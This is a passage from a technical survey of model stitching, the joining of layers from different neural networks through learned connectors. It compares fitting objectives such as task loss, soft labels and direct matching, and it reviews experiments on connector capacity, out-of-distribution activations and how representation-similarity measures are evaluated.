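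The skip connections in that layer also make translation harder. The layer outputs $a + F(a)$, where $F(a)$ is everything the layer adds to its input $a$. If a matrix $M$ would translate the source's activations into the receiver's coordinates, then $F(a)$ has to equal $aM - a$, which generally means changing almost every direction at once. Low-rank changes to frozen weights are poorly suited to that. Attention between tokens is useful only after the connector can translate the activations.

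### Controls for the connector's capacity

A good score from a powerful connector could come from the source network or from what the connector learned during fitting. Researchers have used several controls to distinguish these two explanations.

An untrained source tests whether the connector can learn the task from untrained features. Bansal and colleagues found high penalties at deep cuts with such a source, which rules this out for their 1×1 connectors there. At early cuts, penalties were low even with the untrained source. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that early layers behave much like random ones, and CKA showed the same trend. Alternatively, the connector and the receiver's many remaining layers may be able to work with almost any features that preserve the image. Either way, a good stitch at an early cut is weak evidence that training produced similar features.

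They also used source networks trained on corrupted labels, which are closer to real networks than ones with random weights are. When 10% or 50% of the labels were random, the first half of the layers stitched into a normal network about as well as those of an ordinary source. This no longer held when all the labels were random, so training alone does not guarantee a good stitch.

These results apply only to the connector family that produced them. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that a perceptron might succeed on an untrained source where a 1×1 convolution fails, so each new family needs its own untrained control.

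Full fine-tuning is the extreme case of an over-powerful connector. Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained ResNet-164 and retrained all the layers above them, in effect making the whole upper network the connector. This can fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one, but it is still useful as an upper bound. If fine-tuning succeeds where a small connector fails, the source has the necessary information but not in a format the receiver can use. If both fail, the information may be missing.

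Mai and colleagues needed a different control because their hybrids often did better than either original model. With a linear classifier on top, DINOv2 alone scored 46.7% on fMoW, SigLIP2 53.5% and CLIP, an older model trained on images and captions, 46.4%. A perceptron trained on satellite images might improve any of these models, regardless of which model supplied its input. As a baseline, they inserted the same perceptron into each model at the same depth and trained it the same way. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

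| Source and receiver | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into itself | 41.5 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 into itself | 50.5 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| CLIP into itself | 48.5 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 55.8 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| CLIP into SigLIP2 | 48.3 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 62.9 |
| SigLIP2 into CLIP | 59.8 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 71.9 |

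Most of the improvement comes from the connector. Inserting a perceptron at layer 22, without a second model, raises DINOv2 by 23.2 points and SigLIP2 by 15.4. Replacing the early layers with those of the other model then adds only 2.3 and 2.9 points, respectively. The hybrid with DINOv2 as source has a relative accuracy of 1.34 when compared with the original SigLIP2, but only 1.04 when compared with SigLIP2 with its own perceptron.

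The baseline thus rules out the explanation that the hybrids improved only because they had an extra layer and adapted to new data. The remaining advantage is small but fairly consistent. Across three classification datasets, the hybrids of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 beat both baselines in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions were on a dataset of aircraft photographs.

At layer 6 the baseline is too easy to beat. Inserting the perceptron there lowered DINOv2 from 46.7% to 41.5% and SigLIP2 from 53.5% to 50.5%. A wide enough perceptron could pass the activations through unchanged, so these losses must come from poor optimisation or overfitting. The DINOv2-to-SigLIP2 hybrid beats the better of these baselines by 5.3 points, but it beats the original SigLIP2 by only 2.3.

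Self-stitching also does not show that two models share a format. The CLIP results suggest that the source's information matters most. At layer 22, SigLIP2 feeding CLIP reached 71.9%, while CLIP feeding SigLIP2 reached 62.9%, below SigLIP2's own baseline. Mai and colleagues conclude that a weak source may discard details that a strong receiver cannot recover, but even a weak receiver can use a strong source's features.

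The individual predictions support the same conclusion. With SigLIP2 as source and DINOv2 as receiver at layer 22, the hybrid got 78% of the 149 test images that only the SigLIP2 baseline got right, but only 48% of the 164 that only the DINOv2 baseline got right. With the roles reversed, the figures were 71% for images that only the source's baseline got right and 52% for those that only the receiver's did. On a dataset of butterfly and moth species, however, the source had this advantage only when it was DINOv2, the stronger model there.

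Another control would pair the trained source with an untrained receiver. If the hybrid still did well, the perceptron would be solving the task from the source's features, and the receiver's training would be contributing little.

### From very early to very late layers

By the limiting argument, a sufficiently rich connector should be able to skip most of a network. Traft (2026), in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, tested how far this holds by joining very early layers of image classifiers to very late ones, sometimes from different architectures.

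Traft changes the usual connector in three ways. It resizes the source's grid by interpolation to fit the receiver, replaces the single linear map with nonlinear transformations, and saves computation with a bottleneck that reduces the number of channels before expanding it again. For example, going from 1,024 channels to 256 and back takes about 524,000 weights, half as many as one full 1,024×1,024 matrix. Like a low-rank connector, the bottleneck limits how many numbers pass through at each position, but the nonlinearity lets the connector compute new features from them.

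With these changes, Traft joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a transformer. The hybrid came close to the original models' accuracy on ImageNet. This result is useful for Traft's purpose of assembling new networks from existing parts without retraining them, but it is much weaker as evidence of similarity. When the source stops early and the receiver starts late, the connector has to replace the processing that normally happens in between. Its success therefore mainly shows that the early layers preserved the necessary information and that the connector could learn to extract it.

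### The case for simple connectors and the case for rich ones

Bansal and colleagues argue for simple families of connectors, such as linear maps, because a powerful connector can learn to turn any representation into any other. Sutter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about causal abstraction, where they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy once maps can be nonlinear.

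The opposing argument is that restricting connectors to linear maps also makes an assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear connector would miss a match between features encoded this way. As Almudévar and Ortega point out, two representations can therefore be equivalent under nonlinear maps but not under linear ones. *BioX-Bridge* (2025), which transfers knowledge between models of different physiological signals, makes a practical case for richer connectors. A 1×1 convolution often suffices when the representations are already similar and their shapes match, but not when the two models process different kinds of data.

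Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. A linear connector is a good starting point for testing whether two networks use the same format, because a perceptron can hide a difference in format. There is good reason to use a richer connector when building a hybrid or testing whether a source has the necessary information at all.

Even when rich connectors succeed on everything, how much capacity they need can be informative. Sutter and colleagues found that as language models trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect match. A stitching experiment could test for a similar pattern by fitting a linear connector and then perceptrons of increasing width to both a trained and an untrained source. If the trained source reached a low penalty with a much smaller connector than the untrained one needed, that would be evidence of compatibility, even if both passed at the largest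 width.

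## Fitting the connector by task loss or by direct matching

A connector family usually contains many maps that could join two networks, and the fitting objective determines which one is used. Task-loss matching and soft-label matching score a connector by the stitched network's output, while direct matching scores it by the activations at the cut. The two approaches can produce very different maps from the same family and lead to opposite verdicts about whether the networks are similar.

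### Three objectives

Let $h_T = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$ be the stitched network with connector $T$. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the objectives are

$$\text{task loss:} \quad \min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\text{CE}(y, h_T(x))\big]$$

$$\text{soft labels:} \quad \min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CE}(g(x), h_T(x))\big]$$

$$\text{direct:} \quad \min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \rVert_F^2\big]$$

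Here $\text{CE}(q, p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ is the cross-entropy between desired probabilities $q$ and predicted probabilities $p$. A true label puts probability 1 on the right class. Balogh and Jelasity write the direct objective with unsquared distances, but they solve it with the pseudoinverse, which minimises squared distances and so gives more weight to images with large errors.

In task-loss matching, each training step runs a batch of images through the source, the connector and the receiver, then compares the output with the labels. Backpropagation carries the loss gradient through the receiver to the connector and stops there. The receiver's weights stay frozen, but they still determine what gradient reaches the connector. Soft-label matching works the same way, but uses the output probabilities of the receiver's original network instead of the labels.

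In direct matching, the researcher runs only the early layers of both networks, stores their activations, and fits the connector by least squares. This requires neither labels nor the receiver.

| | Task-loss | Soft-label | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fit compares | output with true label | output with original network's output | connector's output with target representation |
| Needs labels | yes | no | no |
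| Sends gradients through the receiver | yes | yes | no |
| Closed form for affine maps | no | no | yes |

The objectives differ only in the error signal they give the connector. If $a$ is the source's activation row at one position and $\delta$ is the error signal there, the gradient for the connector's matrix is the sum of $a^\top \delta$ over all positions and images. In direct matching, $\delta$ is twice the difference between the connector's output and the target. In the other two methods, it is the gradient backpropagated through the receiver.

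### Right answers or the same answers

Suppose the receiver's original network assigns a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Task-loss matching pushes the hybrid towards "dog", while soft-label matching pushes it to reproduce the original probabilities, including the mistake. Even a perfect copy has a soft-label loss of 0.61, the entropy of the original prediction, so a positive loss does not necessarily mean that the match is poor.

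Csiszárik and colleagues use the name "task loss matching" for both methods. They report that the two gave highly correlated results and that the choice between them did not change their main observations. They used soft labels by default, so most of their results under that name, including those for sparse and low-rank connectors, come from soft-label matching.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, argue that task loss and direct matching are not interchangeable. They fitted connectors between CIFAR-10 networks on images from only some of the ten classes, then tested the stitched networks on all ten. With two or more classes, matching the original network's output probabilities (soft labels) did about as well as direct matching, while task-loss matching consistently did worse. This is probably because the label "airplane" gives no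 information about the other nine classes, whereas the original network's output includes a probability for each of them.

The two methods sometimes behaved similarly. When the source came from a different task, both overfitted to the available classes more than direct matching did. Both also behaved erratically when Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted connectors on adversarial examples (images altered to cause mistakes) using receivers that had not been trained against them.

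The two findings are compatible. Csiszárik and colleagues usually fitted connectors on the receiver's own training data, where a trained network is probably correct and confident on most images. Its soft labels are then almost the same as the true labels. The methods can give different results when the receiver is often wrong or unsure, or when the fitting data omit part of the task.

The choice of score should follow the choice of objective. In *Grounding Functional Similarity*, Athanasiadis and colleagues replace accuracy with agreement probability, which compares the two networks' output probabilities on each image:

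$$\frac{g(x) \cdot h(x)}{\max\big(g(x) \cdot g(x),\; h(x) \cdot h(x)\big)}.$$

For the dog photograph, a hybrid that copies the original output of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 1, and one that confidently answers "dog" scores 0.3. The second hybrid has the higher accuracy.

### Equal distances, unequal consequences

Direct matching can also be misleading about a connector, because errors of the same size can have very different effects on the receiver. Athanasiadis and colleagues illustrate this with three maps whose outputs are equally far from the target. For a numerical example, suppose a receiver has two input coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and gives class A the probability $1/(1 + e^{-2v})$, so $u$ has no effect. The target activation is (10, 1) and the true class is A.

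| Connector's output | Distance from target | Task loss | Soft-label loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
| (10, 2.5) | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| (10, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.31 | 0.83 |

The three outputs score equally well under direct matching. The output (11.5, 1) scores best under soft-label matching because it leaves the receiver's prediction unchanged. The output (10, 2.5) scores best under task-loss matching because it makes the correct prediction more confident than in the original network.

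For small errors, a formula shows how each objective weighs them. Let $e$ be the connector's error on one image, written as a row. Direct matching minimises $e e^\top$, which gives every direction the same weight. The excess loss in soft-label matching is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e\, G\, e^\top, \qquad G = J\,\big(\text{diag}(p) - p^\top p\big)\,J^\top,$$

where $p$ is the row of output probabilities, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the receiver's class scores (its outputs before they become probabilities) with respect to its input activations. The matrix $G$ measures the receiver's sensitivity. At the target activation in the example, its entry is 0.42 for $v$ and 0 for $u$.

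### When variance and relevance conflict

The difference matters most when a connector cannot preserve all the information in the source representation. Suppose that the source and target representations are both $(u, v)$, where $u$ is 10 or −10 and $v$ is 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, so their variances are 100 and 1. The sign of $v$ decides the class. The connector is limited to rank one, so it can pass on only one linear combination of $u$ and $v$.

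| Rank-one connector | Explained variance | Accuracy | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps $u$ (direct matching) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Keeps $v$ (soft-label matching) | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Keeps $v$ and triples it | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Direct matching keeps $u$ because $u$ accounts for $100/101$ of the variance, but the receiver can then classify only at chance level. The other two objectives keep $v$, which accounts for about 1% of the variance but contains all of the class information.

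Task-loss matching keeps increasing $v$ beyond its original scale for as long as training continues, because larger values make the correct predictions more confident and so lower the loss. This moves the connector's output away from anything the receiver normally gets, even though accuracy was already perfect. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching often produces such out-of-distribution activations in real networks.

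The same conflict helps explain why direct matching did worse than soft-label matching in Csiszárik and colleagues' low-rank experiments on Tiny-10 (their ten-layer network) and ResNet-20. But soft-label matching also did better without a rank limit, so the choice of directions may not explain the whole gap. The highest rank limit they used, 16, does not restrict the connector in the first two layers of Tiny-10, which have 16 channels.

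### Why the methods differ even without a rank limit

With an unrestricted linear map, least squares fits each target neuron separately, so fitting a high-variance neuron does not worsen the fit to the others. If the sensitivity matrix $G$ were the same for every image, weighting the errors by it would not improve on the least-squares solution. Task loss and direct matching give different results because a receiver's sensitivity changes from image to image.

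A single neuron before a ReLU is enough to show this. On three images, the source neuron has the values −1, 0 and 1, and the target neuron has −5, 0 and 1. The closest affine map triples the source and subtracts 1.33, which gives −4.33, −1.33 and 1.67. After the ReLU these become 0, 0 and 1.67, while the target values become 0, 0 and 1. Leaving the source unchanged gives the right values after the ReLU. Yet the affine map explains 0.87 of the target's variance before the ReLU and the unchanged source only 0.23, because direct matching also counts the error on the −5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

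Csiszárik and colleagues found some evidence of this effect. They matched Tiny-10's activations just before the ReLU and weighted errors more heavily in direct matching where the target activation was high. The stitched networks performed significantly better than with ordinary least squares, which suggests that high activations matter more than low ones.

They also tried weighting errors by the gradient of the receiver's output, which should have come closer to measuring sensitivity, but saw no consistent gain. The way they built the weights may explain this. They kept the sign of each gradient and then shifted all the weights to be non-negative, so the neurons that lowered the output most strongly got the least weight. One of their four variants used the gradient of the summed class probabilities, which is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

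### The 2021 comparison

In their main comparison, Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks of the same architecture that differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. They used Tiny-10 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They first fitted each affine connector by least squares on the training data, then trained it for 30 epochs on soft labels.

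On ResNet-20, soft-label matching came close to the original accuracy at most cuts, and its lowest relative accuracy was 0.80, after the first convolutional layer. Direct matching did significantly worse and collapsed at several layers. It worked fairly well at the four cuts in the first two groups of residual blocks, so the collapses on this network must have been after the first convolutional layer or in the last group. On Tiny-10, direct matching performed fairly well almost everywhere.

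For Inception V1 they also stitched a source trained on ImageNet into a receiver trained on CelebA. The table gives relative accuracies at four of the nine cuts, from early to late.

| Cut | CelebA source: direct | CelebA source: soft-label | ImageNet source: direct | ImageNet source: soft-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| 4a | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| 4d | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.984 |
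| 5b | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.956 | 0.970 |

The methods nearly agree when both networks were trained on the same data, but at cut 4d with the ImageNet source their scores differ by five points. An ImageNet network probably lacks some of what the CelebA target represents, so it matters more which errors the connector avoids. All these scores make the results look better than they are, because a network that always gave the more common answer for each attribute would already get many answers right.

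Direct matching may do worse partly because of how researchers apply it. The version used by Balogh and Jelasity fits the connector on few images and leaves the receiver's batch-normalisation statistics unchanged, both of which Athanasiadis and colleagues identify as handicaps. When they fitted the same objective by gradient descent on the full training set and let the statistics update, direct matching improved.

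The batch normalisation statistics matter because least squares produces activations that vary too little. If it explains 64% of a neuron's variance, its output has only 80% of the target's standard deviation. Updating the statistics restores the scale, whereas keeping the old ones leaves the signal shrunken. This shrinkage might account for some of the collapses in the 2021 experiments. A shortage of images is a less likely cause, since Csiszárik and colleagues used the training data for their least-squares fits.

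### Similarity scores that fall as the hybrid improves

Csiszárik and colleagues started a connector at the least-squares solution and trained it further. Explained variance fell as the hybrid's performance improved. They ran this experiment ten times at the third layer of Tiny-10 and also tracked CKA and SVCCA. On average CKA fell too, while SVCCA fluctuated with no clear relation to performance.

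Explained variance nevertheless stayed above 0.95 throughout. The connector improved the hybrid's predictions while changing its fit to only a small share of the variance, much as $v$ determined the class while accounting for 1% of the variance. The drop in CKA is stronger evidence of a conflict, because the least-squares solution does not maximise CKA, so CKA could have risen.

The self-stitching experiment that pushed CKA below 0.7 with accuracy unchanged went further. Csiszárik and colleagues used a ResNet three times as wide as the standard ResNet-20, gave CKA a weight of 0.1 in the loss, and trained for only two epochs. The result shows that a receiver can work with activations whose geometry differs from its usual input. Ordinary fitting may not change the geometry this much, because the usual objectives don't reward a low CKA.

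### Starting points and poor local minima

Direct matching with an unrestricted affine map has no poor local minima because its objective is convex, meaning that the error of a weighted average of two connectors is never higher than the same weighted average of their errors. If two connectors both reach the minimum, so does every weighted average of them. Task-loss and soft-label matching are guaranteed to have these properties only when the rest of the receiver is linear up to the final probabilities, as it is at a cut just before the classifier. At earlier cuts, training may produce different connectors depending on where it starts.

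Csiszárik and colleagues measured this dependence by training connectors from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts at every layer of Tiny-10, for three pairs of networks. Most runs reached similar accuracy and the least-squares starts did consistently well, but some random starts got stuck in poor local minima. These bad runs were in the first two layers, where some relative accuracies were below 0.5. From the third layer on, all runs for a given pair and layer were within about two percentage points of one another.

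Mai and colleagues, who used much larger models, also had the most trouble with early cuts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on satellite images after they trained perceptron connectors on the labels, starting from either random weights or a direct-matching solution.

| Cut after layer | DINOv2 to SigLIP2: random start | direct-matching start | SigLIP2 to DINOv2: random start | direct-matching start |
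|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1 | 33.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 57.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 52.6 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| 14 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 69.4 |
| 18 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| 22 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 72.1 |

Mai and colleagues attribute the failures at early cuts to the long stack of frozen layers between the connector and the loss. The gradient starts from a single pooled summary of the image and has to pass through all of these layers, so it may give the connector little useful guidance.

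A direct-matching start helped in nine of the twelve cases, but it did not solve the problem at layer 2. At that layer, from DINOv2 to SigLIP2, direct matching followed only by training a linear classifier reached 49.4%. Training the connector further on the labels reduced this to 33.1%. Gradients that weaken over a long path cannot be the whole explanation, because they would have left the good starting point mostly intact. Overfitting or overly large training steps seem more likely, and the training loss would help distinguish between them.

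This result also reverses the usual ranking of the two methods. In the small networks studied in 2021, training on the receiver's outputs generally beat direct matching. Here direct matching did about twice as well as task-loss matching from a random start, even though it fit the connector without labels.

### Why measured performance is only a lower bound

Both kinds of fitting give only a lower bound on how well the connector family could perform. This is because task-loss matching has the right objective but may stop in a poor local minimum, while direct matching can find the exact optimum of its own objective, but the closest map may not work best in the receiver.

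The bound also affects the information-theoretic interpretation of stitching. Almudévar and Ortega describe the optimal connector as a way to estimate how much usable information the target representation adds to the source. Their formula requires the lowest loss that any connector in the family can achieve, so a badly trained connector makes the target seem to add more than it does.

Researchers can tighten the bound by fitting the same family in several ways, choosing the best connector on validation data and measuring its performance on separate test data. A least-squares fit takes little enough compute to include every time, both as a candidate connector and as a starting point for further training.

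## Tests of the two fitting methods on layers whose match is known

When task-loss matching and direct matching disagree, one way to judge them is to test both on layers whose match seems obvious in advance. A layer should match itself better than it matches any other layer in the same network, and it should match its counterpart in a retrained copy better than the copy's other layers.

### Late layers stitched into early ones

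Doubts about task-loss matching grew when researchers stitched layers at different depths. Csiszárik and colleagues had tried this with two ResNet-20s in an appendix. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues did it on a larger scale, using the labels to train connectors between all the blocks of 16 small ResNets (10 to 18 layers, each more than 90% accurate on CIFAR-10). They expected each layer to match one layer in the other network, or at most a few neighbouring ones.

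Instead, accuracy was near 90% whenever the source's cut was at least as deep as the receiver's, relative to the length of each network. If the source is cut after block $i$ of $I$ and the receiver after block $j$ of $J$, the condition is

$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

The output of the sixth block in an eight-block network could replace the output of any of the first three blocks in a four-block network. Stitches from early layers into late ones did much worse. The same triangular pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34.

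If accuracy measures similarity, a late layer is similar to every layer before it, which contradicts the usual view that layers at different depths hold different information. Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers may still contain everything the receiver needs, either because they keep most of the image's detail or because the receiver needs only the class. Or the connector may be "hacking" the receiver by giving it activations that differ from the target representation but still produce the right answers.

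To test for hacking, they fitted a second set of connectors by direct matching and compared how far each set's outputs were from the target. They expected the task-trained connectors' outputs to be many orders of magnitude further away. At corresponding depths, the task-trained connectors' average squared error was about 3 to 300 times as large, depending on the group of networks, and they judged the result inconclusive. Squared error alone cannot settle the question because it does not show whether a distance is large compared with the normal variation among the receiver's activations.

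The two explanations are also compatible. In the last block of a trained classifier, images of the same class form a tight cluster. An affine map on 512 channels can generally send ten cluster centres to any ten points, so the connector only has to map each class to one activation that the receiver classifies correctly. A receiver cut after its first block still has most of its layers to classify these activations, which need not resemble those of any photograph. The clustered noise that Smith and colleagues stitched probably succeeded in the same way.

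### A layer against itself and against its counterpart

Balogh and Jelasity designed two checks with known answers to study this puzzle. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, each from a different random initialisation. The ResNets averaged 93.57% accuracy and the transformers 88.86%. The layers they compared were the outputs of each ResNet's 8 residual blocks and each transformer's 12 blocks.

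The check within a network uses self-stitching. Joining block 3 to itself only inserts a connector, joining block 3 to block 5 skips two blocks, and joining block 5 to block 3 runs two blocks twice. The check between networks follows Kornblith and colleagues, who used corresponding layers to argue that CKA is better than earlier indices.

Every connector started from a least-squares fit on 100 images. For task-loss matching, Balogh and Jelasity then trained the connector on the labels for 30 epochs. They gave direct matching a functional score, the relative accuracy of the stitched network, and a structural score based on the remaining distance between the connector's output and the target. The table shows how often each measure gave the highest similarity to the correct layer. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation.

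| Measure | Same layer, ResNet-18 | Same layer, ViT-Ti | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, functional | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, structural | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
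| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

The perfect scores in the first two columns are easy to achieve. Any distance between a representation and itself is zero, so the structural measures could hardly fail. Functional direct matching is also easy here, because the best connector from a layer to itself is the identity, which leaves the network unchanged. Task-loss matching starts from the same identity map but still fails, so its failures must come from training on labels.

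On ResNet-18, task-loss matching does poorly in the check between networks partly because it uses accuracy as the score and partly because of its fitting objective. The same direct-matching connectors find the right layer 92.50% of the time when judged by distance, but only 66.39% when judged by accuracy. Training the connectors on the labels lowers the accuracy-based figure to 35.28%.

On the transformers, direct matching has almost no advantage when judged by accuracy. Of the 540 layers to identify (45 pairs of networks with 12 blocks each), functional direct matching gets 64 right and task-loss matching gets 54, while guessing would get 45. CKA identifies only about a third. Balogh and Jelasity connect these low scores with earlier evidence that vision transformers represent images differently from convolutional networks. The case for direct matching in this check therefore rests on a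 single architecture, although fitting on only 100 images may have limited its performance, as Athanasiadis and colleagues argue.

### Near-ties among very different layers

The table gives relative accuracies from the first check for task-loss matching within ResNet-18, covering five of the eight blocks.

| Source block | Into block 1 | Into block 2 | Into block 4 | Into block 6 | Into block 8 |
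|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every block scores 1.00 with itself in this table, so another block can score higher only by a margin too small to show after rounding. The pass rate of 63.75% therefore partly reflects how small chance differences in training decide near-ties.

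The near-ties are the stronger evidence against task-loss matching. The first block of a ResNet represents an image on a 32×32 grid and has done very little processing, while the last block uses a 4×4 grid and has largely separated images by class. Task-loss matching gives this pair a score of 1.00, the same as for two identical layers, so the score cannot measure how similar the representations are.

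The problem also occurs with larger images. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched a ViT-Ti trained on ImageNet to itself, five epochs of task-loss training were enough to produce high similarity between distant layers.

### Activations the receiver does not normally get

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss matching succeeds by producing out-of-distribution activations. To check this, they adapted a method for spotting unusual images to recognise such activations at each layer.

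For a given layer, they first trained a separate network, the detector, to classify images from that layer's activations. The detector gives each class a score $s_k$, and these scores determine the energy of the activation:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{s_k}.$$

Ten scores of 0 give an energy of −2.3, while one score of 25 and nine of 0 give about −25. Low energy therefore means that the detector gives at least one class a high score.

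They then trained the detector further to separate familiar activations from unfamiliar ones. The familiar ones came from synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and the training penalised energies above −25. The unfamiliar ones came from a set of 300,000 unrelated images, and the training penalised energies below −7. They never trained the detector on a connector's output.

Finally, they compared the energies of the connector's outputs with those of the target activations. They measured the difference by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connector output has higher energy than a randomly chosen target activation. An AUROC of 0.5 means that energy does not distinguish the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them completely. These are the values for the same ResNet-18 stitches.

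| Source block | Into block 1 | Into block 2 | Into block 4 | Into block 6 | Into block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The eight blocks give 28 stitches from a later block into an earlier one. All have a relative accuracy of at least 0.97, and 18 have an AUROC of at least 0.9. In those 18, the receiver stays accurate on activations that the detector easily distinguishes from the receiver's own.

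The result for the stitch from block 6 to itself is more surprising. The connector began as the identity, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 and leave the accuracy unchanged. Training on the labels left the accuracy the same to two decimals but raised the AUROC to 0.89. In the transformers, task-loss matching often produced out-of-distribution activations even between corresponding layers, whereas direct matching reached high accuracy only when its activations were in-distribution.

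Another possible cause was the change in grid size. Blocks 1 and 2 have the same grid, but the output of any later block must be enlarged before it can feed block 1. With block 1 as the receiver, the AUROC rises from 0.53 when the source is block 2 to 1.00 when it is block 3. Balogh and Jelasity therefore built a ResNet in which every layer has the same grid size. Task-loss matching still joined distant layers with high accuracy and produced out-of-distribution activations. The transformers, whose blocks all have the same shape, also count against this explanation.

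The detectors provide good evidence that task-loss matching often produces unusual activations, but this does not explain every failure. When block 2 feeds block 1, the relative accuracy is 1.00 and the detector's AUROC is 0.53. When block 5 feeds block 4, the figures are 0.99 and 0.51. In both cases the wrong layer gets an almost perfect score, and the detector distinguishes its activations from normal ones at close to chance level.

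The detector can also miss unusual activations. The AUROC is 0.10 for block 8 feeding block 7, and 0.29 for block 7 feeding itself. Values well below 0.5 mean that the connector's outputs usually have lower energy than the real activations, so the detector scores them as more typical. Training probably exaggerated the features that identify each class, as in the earlier example where task-loss matching kept enlarging the coordinate that decided the class. This score does not count activations that are unusual in this way as out-of-distribution.

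Balogh and Jelasity say the connector's outputs fool the receiver. For a layer stitched to itself, a simpler explanation may be enough. Many changes to the connector hardly affect accuracy, so little keeps it at the identity, while weight decay and the pressure towards more confident predictions push it away.

### Correlation with what a layer can be used for

The checks on layer identity give only a right or wrong answer. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed a graded alternative in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a representation can be used for, and specific, meaning it ignores changes that do not.

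The usual standard is probing accuracy, $F$, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations. The researcher picks the representation $A$ with the highest probing accuracy as a reference. For every other representation $B$, they calculate the difference in probing accuracy, $|F(A) - F(B)|$, and the distance $d(A,B)$ under the measure being tested. The result is the rank correlation between these two lists, which is 1 if they put the representations in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.

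Ding and colleagues developed the tests mostly on BERT, a language model, and found a weakness in each popular index. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the measured change exceeded the usual difference between training runs. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, and probing accuracy on a two-way sentiment task had by then dropped from 80% to 63%. With projection-weighted CCA, they had to delete only about 55%, but the index gave a larger distance between layer 7 in two training runs than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. Procrustes distance did fairly well on both tests, and they recommended it.

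Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests on ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti, each trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. To test sensitivity, they replaced the activations of later blocks with low-rank approximations. To test specificity, they compared all the blocks across training runs. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations (Spearman's $\rho$) over the six combinations of network and dataset.

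| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, functional | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, structural | 0.75 to 0.91 | about 0 to 0.98 |
| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | about 0 to 0.99 |

Functional direct matching is the most consistent. CKA is about as good on specificity but weaker on sensitivity, and Procrustes distance shows no significant correlation in the specificity test for transformers on SVHN. (One setting contains an apparent copying error. For block 5 of the SVHN ResNets, the sensitivity results of four measures repeat, digit for digit, the specificity results for transformers on CIFAR-10. Leaving that setting out does not change the ranges in the table.)

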